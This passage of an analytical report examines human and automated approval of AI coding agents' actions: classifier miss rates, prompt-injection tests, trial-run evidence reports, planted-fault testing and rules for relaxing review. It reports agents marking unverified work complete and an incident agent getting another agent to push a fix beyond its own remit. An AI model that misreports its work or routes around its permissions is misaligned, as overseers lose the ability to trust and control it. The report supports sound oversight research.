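| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

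The classifier does much worse when instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 128 prompts that deliberately left the target or risk of an operation unclear. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate of up to 81 percent from outside testing, with 36.8 percent of actions beyond the classifier's scope. Many of those actions were probably file edits, which the classifier doesn't check. An agent could do serious damage by editing a deployment's configuration file.

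Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode through prompt injection, and no attempt succeeded. Anthropic paid for that evaluation, and the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, would like more independent confirmation.

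These results are hard to combine into a single catch rate because each comes from a different set of actions. The 89 percent figure is for clearly dangerous commands, and a company whose engineers give vague instructions should expect a lower rate.

Auto mode has been the built-in default on every Claude Code plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though it had just found that people miss 86 percent of dangerous commands. The recommendation makes sense if people catch far more when they deliberately review one important change than when they glance at a permission request, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence that they do.

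### When a person carries out the agent's advice

A company could deny agents all access to production and have engineers carry out every change. An engineer would then control each action but might not check it. In the Amazon store outage, for example, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki. Roytburg quotes Amazon as saying that "an agent" had inferred the advice, while the statement on Amazon's site now refers to "an AI tool".

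The engineer made the change, so a gate that applies only to agents would not have stopped it. The log would probably have recorded it as an ordinary human action. Amazon doesn't say what the advice was or what the engineer checked before acting on it, but nobody seems to have noticed in time that the wiki was out of date.

This kind of mistake is easy to make because the agent reads the wiki page and the engineer reads only the agent's summary, which gives a clear instruction with no sign of its age. An engineer who read the page itself might have noticed its date or an old server name.

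Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, but guidance helps only if engineers remember it mid-task. A stronger control would apply the same rules to changes submitted by agents and engineers. The execution system would do a dry run, and someone other than the engineer would approve the result. The tool should also show the source and date of each fact behind its advice, so that the engineer can check it against the live system.

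### A procedure for reviewing requests

Six measures could make approval more than a formality. They have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Measure | What it means at the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few requests | Bob sees changes to production, not every command | Mixed: people catch less after many requests, but fewer requests didn't help in Yan's experiment |
| Whole plans | One request covers the change, its release and its rollback | Indirect: users reject plans more often than commands |
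| Independent evidence | The execution system reports what the change does | Strong for AI approvers, but not tested with people |
| Knowledge and authority | Bob looks after the database and can refuse | Not tested in these studies |
| Enough time | Bob has no other duties while he reviews | Not tested in these studies |
| Planted faults | Some requests contain a harmless fake fault | Shown to measure the catch rate, but not to improve it |

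One version of Yan's experiment suggests that sending people fewer requests doesn't make them good at judging the ones they see. A model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to a person, including all seven that went too far. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds when they reviewed all 18 actions. They still approved 46.1 percent of the actions that went too far, slightly more than the 40.3 percent approved when people reviewed everything. Participants saw few requests in either case, so the experiment can't show what happens when the number falls from 100 to ten.

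A reviewer who approves a whole plan rather than each command gets fewer requests and can see how the steps fit together. Deleting a table looks alarming as a single command but may be sensible if an earlier step copies its contents elsewhere. The approval should still lapse if the agent adds or changes a step.

Showing approvers evidence of a command's effects has the best experimental support. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs a proposed command in an isolated copy of the workspace before anyone approves it. Caper records which files the command changed and which outside addresses it tried to contact, then gives the approver a short report. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state.

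One test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. An AI approver that read only the conversation blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions because it could not tell them from the dangerous ones. With Caper's report, it blocked 1.0 percent. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm also fell, from 17.6 to 7.8 percent.

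Human reviewers might benefit just as much, since they face the same problem when a command hides its effects. But they may also skim the report, so a team has to measure whether the report helps its own reviewers. The report should be short. In tests on another set of tasks, Caper's reports were typically under one kilobyte, compared with more than 60 kilobytes for the raw record. A trial run can also miss malicious code that detects the test and delays its damage until later.

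In the survey of 203 developers, those who read the line-by-line changes were less likely to approve production changes and destructive commands without close review. Reading the changes may lead to closer review, or careful people may simply do both. Reviewers should look at the evidence before reading the agent's explanation, because an explanation that sounds reasonable can shape what they look for. Anthropic withholds explanations from its classifier for much the same reason.

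Bob's knowledge of the database and his freedom to refuse matter here, as they do for any deployment, but his refusal must also stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the action.

How long a review should take depends on the change. The shop could start by timing Bob on a few realistic requests when he isn't in a hurry, then allow that much time for reviews. If he routinely spends 30 seconds approving requests that take 20 minutes to review properly, he probably isn't reading the evidence.

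### Two requests for the same database change

In one Caper test, a user asked an agent to run a database migration, a script that changes how a database stores its data. The command, `make migrate`, looked routine but also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode, which the researchers ran with other companies' models in place of Claude, allowed it. The effects report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper's approver blocked the command.

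Suppose the same thing happens at the shop. Alice wants customers to be able to add a gift message to an order, and the agent writes a migration. A poor request might look like this:

> Run `make migrate` on the shop database to add gift messages. I have checked the migration and all tests pass. This is a safe, routine change.
>
> Approve / Always approve / Refuse

Everything Bob could use to judge this request comes from the agent. The command doesn't show that the migration deletes tables, and the tests pass because none of them uses those tables. Bob could find the problem by reading the script, but nothing in the request gives him a reason to. He also can't tell from the request whether "the shop database" means staging or production. If he chooses "Always approve", he authorises every future migration without seeing it.

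A good request for the same change takes most of its information from elsewhere:

| Part of the request | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected effect | Deletes three tables containing 48,000 records | Trial run on a restored backup |
| Use of those tables | The refunds program read one of them 312 times last week | Database log |
| Purpose | Let customers add a gift message | Alice's ticket |
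| Intended effect | Adds one column to the orders table | Trial run |
| Exact action | Runs this version of the migration once, on production, before 3 p.m. | Execution system |
| Undoing it | Removing the column takes seconds; restoring the tables takes 40 minutes and loses any changes since the backup | Last restore test |
| Not checked | Effect on the site's speed at busy times | Execution system |
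| Choices | Approve everything, approve only the new column, ask for a different plan, or refuse | Execution system |

Bob can now see that the migration deletes data that is unrelated to gift messages and that another program needs. He can approve the new column and refuse the deletions. The agent then prepares a migration that only adds the column, and this migration goes through its own trial run. In the Caper test, the agent responded to the refusal similarly, by backing up the database and running only the part of the migration that the user wanted.

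A reviewer may not read to the end, so ordinary software should put any deletion, new permission or contact with an outside service at the top of what the reviewer sees, whether or not the agent rates it as important. The agent can help explain these effects, but it shouldn't decide which ones to leave out.

If Bob can only approve or refuse a request, he can't tell the agent whether to drop one step or rethink the whole plan. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating these two kinds of refusal and making it clear whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who approved the last ten requests may just have been tired. The good request therefore has no "Always approve" button, and the shop lists any pre-approved actions separately.

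Nobody has tested these two requests on people. The shop could test them by showing each version to half of its engineers and counting how many notice the deleted tables.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

A company can measure how many dangerous requests its reviewers catch by planting some, as Anthropic did. The execution system takes a real request and adds a fault to the version the reviewer sees, such as deleting an extra table or applying a staging change to production. It discards any approval of the altered request, so the fault can't reach the live system. Whether the reviewer approves or rejects the altered request, the system then discloses the fault and shows the original request for review.

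Engineers should first test in staging that the system discards any approval of a planted fault. They should not plant faults during live incidents, when even a short distraction is harmful.

Reviewers should know that planted faults exist, but not when to expect them. Knowing about them may make reviewers more alert, which is welcome if the company keeps planting faults. If it plants them for only one month a year, the result will probably overstate how careful reviewers are in the other eleven.

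Small companies will need a long time to measure how often their reviewers catch faults. If the shop handles 100 requests a month and plants faults in five of them, it will have 60 results after a year. If Bob and his colleagues catch 30, their true catch rate is probably between 38 and 62 percent. That range is narrow enough to show that they do better than Anthropic's testers, but too wide to detect a small improvement from a new request form.

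An organization that tests reviewers with planted faults should also count how often they refuse harmless requests. A reviewer who worries about missing a planted fault can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Managers shouldn't use the scores to punish individuals, because that would give reviewers more reason to refuse harmless requests.

If a classifier checks requests before people see them, the planted faults should be ones that the classifier allows. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands but only 5 percent of those the classifier missed, and the second figure measures how much human review adds to the classifier. Vague instructions are a good source of such faults because the classifier often wrongly treats them as consent.

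If reviewers still catch only a small share of dangerous actions after the organization has improved its approval requests, approval isn't providing much protection, and the organization should rely more on narrower permissions, staged rollouts and tested backups. For changes that it can neither stage nor undo, an engineer could work out the change independently and compare it with the agent's version before anyone runs either.

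## What heavy review costs and when to relax it

Suppose the online shop's agents produce 40 changes a day that need approval, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. The shop then needs 20 hours of review a day, which takes five engineers if each can review carefully for about four hours. At 80 changes a day, it needs ten. The shop can double its agents' output in an afternoon by running more of them, but it may need months to find five more people who know the system well enough to reject a bad change.

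### How a queue forms

If the shop keeps five reviewers while its agents produce 50 changes a day, the queue grows by ten changes a day. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one waits five working days for a reviewer.

Waits grow long even before reviewers run out of hours, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose Bob is available to review for eight hours a day and each request takes him 30 minutes on average, so he can handle 16 a day. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as 30 minutes × u / (1 − u), where u is the share of those eight hours that Bob spends reviewing.

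| Requests a day | Share of Bob's day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 75% | 1.5 hours |
| 14 | 88% | 3.5 hours |
| 15 | 94% | 7.5 hours |

Increasing Bob's load from 12 requests to 15 adds a quarter to his work but makes the wait five times as long. A team that wants quick approvals therefore has to leave its reviewers some spare time. Sharing one queue among several reviewers also shortens the wait, but a database change may then go to a reviewer who doesn't know the database.

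Review also takes up the code author's time. Bhati cites a Google study in which authors spent about 60 minutes of active work getting an average change from review to submission, though an agent could do some of that work. Bhati also cites research on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which found that autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180 percent but the number of releases by only 30 percent. Review probably explains some of the difference, along with testing and integration.

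### A company that doubled its output

A team that can't hire more reviewers has to review fewer changes or spend less time on each. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that one mid-sized software company did both. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

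| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its baseline. The number of developers also increased, so total volume grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

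If 68 percent of 3.1 times as many pull requests had a human review, the number with one still rose about 2.4-fold, but the number without one rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours or so from first commit to merge. That threshold fell in early 2026, mainly because fewer pull requests received a human comment. The company didn't get faster at careful review. For pull requests that did receive a human comment, the threshold was 63 hours before the increase, peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

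Reverts didn't increase as a share of pull requests, and authors were no more likely to need a bug fix after AI-written changes than expected from other changes. This may mean that the missing reviews had not been preventing much harm. But people revert a change only when they notice a problem, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents or hidden defects. Their results therefore rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one.

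Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* reports that the engineering-analytics company Faros AI examined two years of data from about 22,000 developers and found that the chance of a production incident per merged change more than tripled. Pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3 percent. These two trends don't prove that missing reviews caused the incidents. Faros AI also sells tools for measuring such problems.

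AI probably doesn't account for the whole doubling in He and colleagues' study. When they compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. The company also had unlimited tool budgets and many new codebases, so other companies may see smaller gains.

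Open-source projects show a similar reduction in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI received no explicit review before projects closed them. Changes from people with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members.

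### Research on approval boards

Before agents wrote much code, many companies required a committee or senior manager to approve significant changes. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now at Google, surveyed human teams about this practice. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

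DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to release changes in large batches, which fail more often and are harder to repair. The survey data supported this. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a 2018 book by DORA's founders that calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all."

These surveys can't establish that conclusion. A company whose releases often fail may create an approval board for that reason, and a bank with fragile old software may have both a board and slow releases. If boards mostly exist where changes are riskiest, and they bring the failure rate down to the average, a survey will show no difference even though the boards helped. Respondents also reported their own approval processes and performance.

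The findings are about approval from outside the team, so they aren't evidence against Bob reviewing a database change he understands. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by colleagues, supported by automated tests, with additional scrutiny for high-risk changes, and lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake. It also advises making the ordinary process fast enough to use in an emergency, which would give engineers less reason to bypass it.

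Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated with much better availability, but sending every change to a review board was not. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that change management was most effective at firms with more automation and less manual approval. Both are industry surveys whose sponsors sold automation tools, and their results are correlations.

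DORA's newer work is more about AI than approval boards. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes in organisations without strong automated testing, version control and fast feedback. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, found in interviews and other qualitative evidence that engineers often use the time they save writing code to check it. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a podcast summary of DORA's May 2026 report, lists weak reviews among the conditions under which AI worsens an organisation's existing problems. This research supports good review and testing, but it doesn't examine whether a person should approve an agent's deployment.

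### Keeping gates on costly actions

If a few changes carry most of the risk, a company can cut most of its review work and lose little protection. Suppose two of the shop's 40 daily changes could each cause a $500,000 loss, while the other 38 could each cause only a $5,000 loss because a staged rollout would quickly catch a fault. As in the earlier deployment example, 1 percent of changes are harmful, reviewers stop half of those, and each review costs $200, including the delay.

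| Policy | Expected harm prevented per day | Cost of review per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 40 changes | $5,950 | $8,000 |
| Review only the two costly ones | $5,000 | $400 |

Reviewing every change costs more than it saves, but reviewing only the two costly ones keeps 84 percent of the benefit for a twentieth of the cost. Even if Bob spent three hours on each of those two, the shop would save 14 of the 20 reviewer-hours that full review takes.

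This depends on sorting the changes correctly. If the shop wrongly puts a $500,000 change among the 38, nobody will review it. Uncertain changes should therefore still be reviewed, and someone should regularly check a few of those that skip review.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that has never caused harm may have been lucky. If it fails independently with probability p on each attempt, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1 percent failure rate and 300 attempts, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 300 attempts without a failure, a team can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n attempts without a failure, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3 / n.

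A single failure in 300 attempts raises that limit to about 1.6 percent. With one failure, the team would need about 475 attempts to show a failure rate below 1 percent.

Under the approval rule, review is not worthwhile when the failure rate p is below (c + d) / (r × L). If the total cost of review (c + d) is $200 and the reviewer stops half of harmful changes (r = 0.5), this threshold is $400 / L. The table assumes ten attempts a day and 250 working days a year.

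| Loss from one failure | Acceptable failure rate | Clean attempts needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 8% | About 38 | 4 days |
| $50,000 | 0.8% | About 375 | 8 weeks |
| $500,000 | 0.08% | About 3,750 | 18 months |
| $5 million | 0.008% | About 37,500 | 15 years |

If reviewers catch fewer than half of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the table's evidence requirements are too high. But such a team should first try to improve its reviews or its other protections.

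The strongest reason to keep requiring human approval for rare actions that could do the most damage is that a team usually can't collect enough evidence to justify removing it before the agent changes. Anthropic released at least three new models in the six months from September 2025 to February 2026, during He and colleagues' study, so a record that takes 18 months to build would cover several different models.

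Even a long record of clean changes can be misleading. The attempts may not be independent, since 300 updates to the same file may all succeed for the same reason. They may not include any attacks. Some failures may still be hidden, so the team should count a change as clean only after it has been in production for a few weeks.

Teams should also count every attempt rather than wait for a long streak of successes. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time takes about 1,900 attempts, on average, to get 300 clean ones in a row. If the team restarts the count after each failure without changing the agent, almost any agent can eventually pass.

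### A procedure for relaxing a gate

Suppose ten of the shop's 40 daily changes only reword messages on the checkout page. The shop wants an agent to approve these, which would save five reviewer-hours a day. The worst wording error, such as promising a refund the shop doesn't offer, might cost $50,000.

1. Choose one narrow action. The exemption covers edits to the file of checkout messages and nothing else, and ordinary software checks that no other file has changed. "Low-risk changes" would be too vague, because the agent would have to decide what is low-risk.
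2. Set the requirements before seeing any results. The table suggests about 375 changes that the agent would have approved, none of them harmful. The team also decides what counts as harm.
3. Run the agent in shadow mode, while Bob makes the real decisions without seeing its answers. Someone else settles any disagreement.
4. Let the agent approve changes within limits. The shop might allow 15 a day, release each one in stages and let any engineer ask for a human review.
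5. Keep checking a sample of its approvals.
6. Restore the gate after a failure or a significant change to the agent.

In shadow mode, the team should plant some faults and count how many the agent refuses. It shouldn't rely on how often the agent agrees with Bob, because if one change in 100 is harmful, an agent that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 99 percent of the time. The team should also count the good changes that the agent refuses, because these return to Bob and reduce the time saved.

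The sample has to be large enough to reveal a decline in the agent's performance. If a reviewer checks two of the agent's ten daily approvals and 5 percent of its approvals start to be harmful, the reviewer would take ten working days on average to find the first one, even if they recognise every harmful approval they check. By then the agent would have approved about five harmful changes. Checking all ten for the first two weeks would reveal an early problem sooner, and the team can then concentrate on the longest or most unusual edits.

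Software should restore required human review when monitoring links an outage or a rollback to one of the agent's approvals, and anyone on the team should be able to restore it by hand. Review should return even if a staged rollout stops the failure early, because the agent still approved a harmful change. Before relaxing review again, someone has to find the cause and decide whether the exemption was too broad.

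The gate should also return when the company changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. After a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent for the first time asked another agent to push a fix, even though its own permissions hadn't changed. To save time, the shop can run its recorded requests through the new model overnight and compare the answers with the known outcomes. If the agents that write the changes also have a new model, this test won't reveal new kinds of mistakes, so Bob should still approve the next 50 or so changes himself.

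Restoring the review gate adds five hours of review a day for Bob and his colleagues. If the shop has already given them other work, a queue will form within days and they will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. The shop should decide in advance which work to postpone, or have its agents make fewer changes until it lifts the gate again.

### Automatic approval at Anthropic and Intercom

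Anthropic and Intercom, which makes customer-service software, both let agents approve some code without a person. Clinton supports Anthropic's approach by citing Intercom's figure that 19 percent of its pull requests are approved this way. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* confirms the figure for the company's two main codebases, where it says agents drive more than 93 percent of pull requests.

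| | Anthropic | Intercom |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether a person must approve | The risk tier of the code; some entire codebases always need a person | The size, complexity and scope of the change; any engineer can ask for a human review |
| Trial before use | Shadow mode, plus attempts to slip malicious changes past the new reviewer | A test on past changes, then a pilot of just over 100 pull requests |
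| Checks afterwards | People review a sample weighted towards risky changes | The engineer who ships a change watches it in production; the company logs every approval |
| Published result | Automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | No reverts in the pilot |

Anthropic's rule protects the most sensitive code however small the change is. Intercom's rule encourages engineers to make small changes, which are easier to check and reverse. But a small change can still be dangerous. The O'Brien fix, for example, deleted only a few lines. A company could combine the two rules by letting agents approve only small changes in low-risk code.

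Intercom's reviewing agent can sometimes catch problems that a person would miss. In a test on past changes, it flagged a one-line edit to some text. Engineers first thought the agent was wrong, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. This is a single example that the company chose, but it shows that an exemption for wording changes needs some checks.

The pilot is weak evidence that automatic approval is safe. With no reverts in about 100 changes, the true revert rate could be as high as 3 percent. Intercom reports that engineers revert 0.53 percent of its AI-written backend code. At that rate, a batch of 100 changes would have no reverts 59 percent of the time, whoever approved them. The company then let 497 changes written by Claude go through without human review in four weeks, but it doesn't say how many it reverted.

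Intercom compares the 0.53 percent with 5.39 percent for backend code written by people. The comparison is by who wrote the code rather than who approved it, and people still approve most of Intercom's AI-written code. The few changes that people write may also be the hardest.

Clinton also mentions that Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35 percent. Intercom credits those results to a nine-month effort to double productivity, and automatic approval was only one part of it. He et al. don't name the company they studied, but its goal closely resembles Intercom's, so the two accounts may not be independent evidence.

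Merged code at Intercom reaches production in 12 minutes on average, so an agent that approves a merge there in effect approves a deployment.

In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports a longer clean record at the marketing-software company Customer.io, which had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests and whose time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. A record of that length is still consistent with an incident rate of up to about 0.6 percent. Under the shop's assumptions, that rate would be acceptable for changes that could cost $50,000 but not for those that could cost $500,000.

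Anthropic does not publish the share of changes that its agents approve or how many of those approvals turned out to be wrong. Its samples should provide the number of wrong approvals, which would be more useful to other companies than the share of past bugs that the reviewers might have caught.

### Proposed evidence requirements

Several researchers have proposed rules for how much evidence an agent should provide before it gets more freedom. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) defines levels of autonomy, each with its own evidence requirements. The paper's system accepts an agent's statement that it has finished a task only after an independent check, such as a test run after the last edit.

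In 45 real coding sessions, an estimated 23.4 percent of the episodes in which an agent edited code (plausible range 17 to 36 percent) ended without an independent check after the last edit. Agents marked 322 tasks as complete after editing code, but 186 of those had no check between the edit and that claim. An agent's own list of completed work would therefore be a poor basis for relaxing a review requirement.

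Khan and Kumar K S tested the part of their system that records and checks evidence. That part only observes agents and leaves enforcement to a separate system, so they haven't shown that their autonomy levels would prevent harm. Bhati describes an "autonomy budget" that would give an agent more or less freedom depending on risk and evidence, but says this idea, too, still needs validation.

Kang's rule for relaxing approval at banks has not been tested in production either, and Google publishes no error rate for the incident agents it lets act without approval.

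Before adopting such a rule, a company could test it on its own records by finding when the rule would have relaxed each gate and counting the harmful changes that reviewers stopped after that date. If the rule would have let through a change that could have cost $500,000, the company should require more evidence or leave that gate in place.
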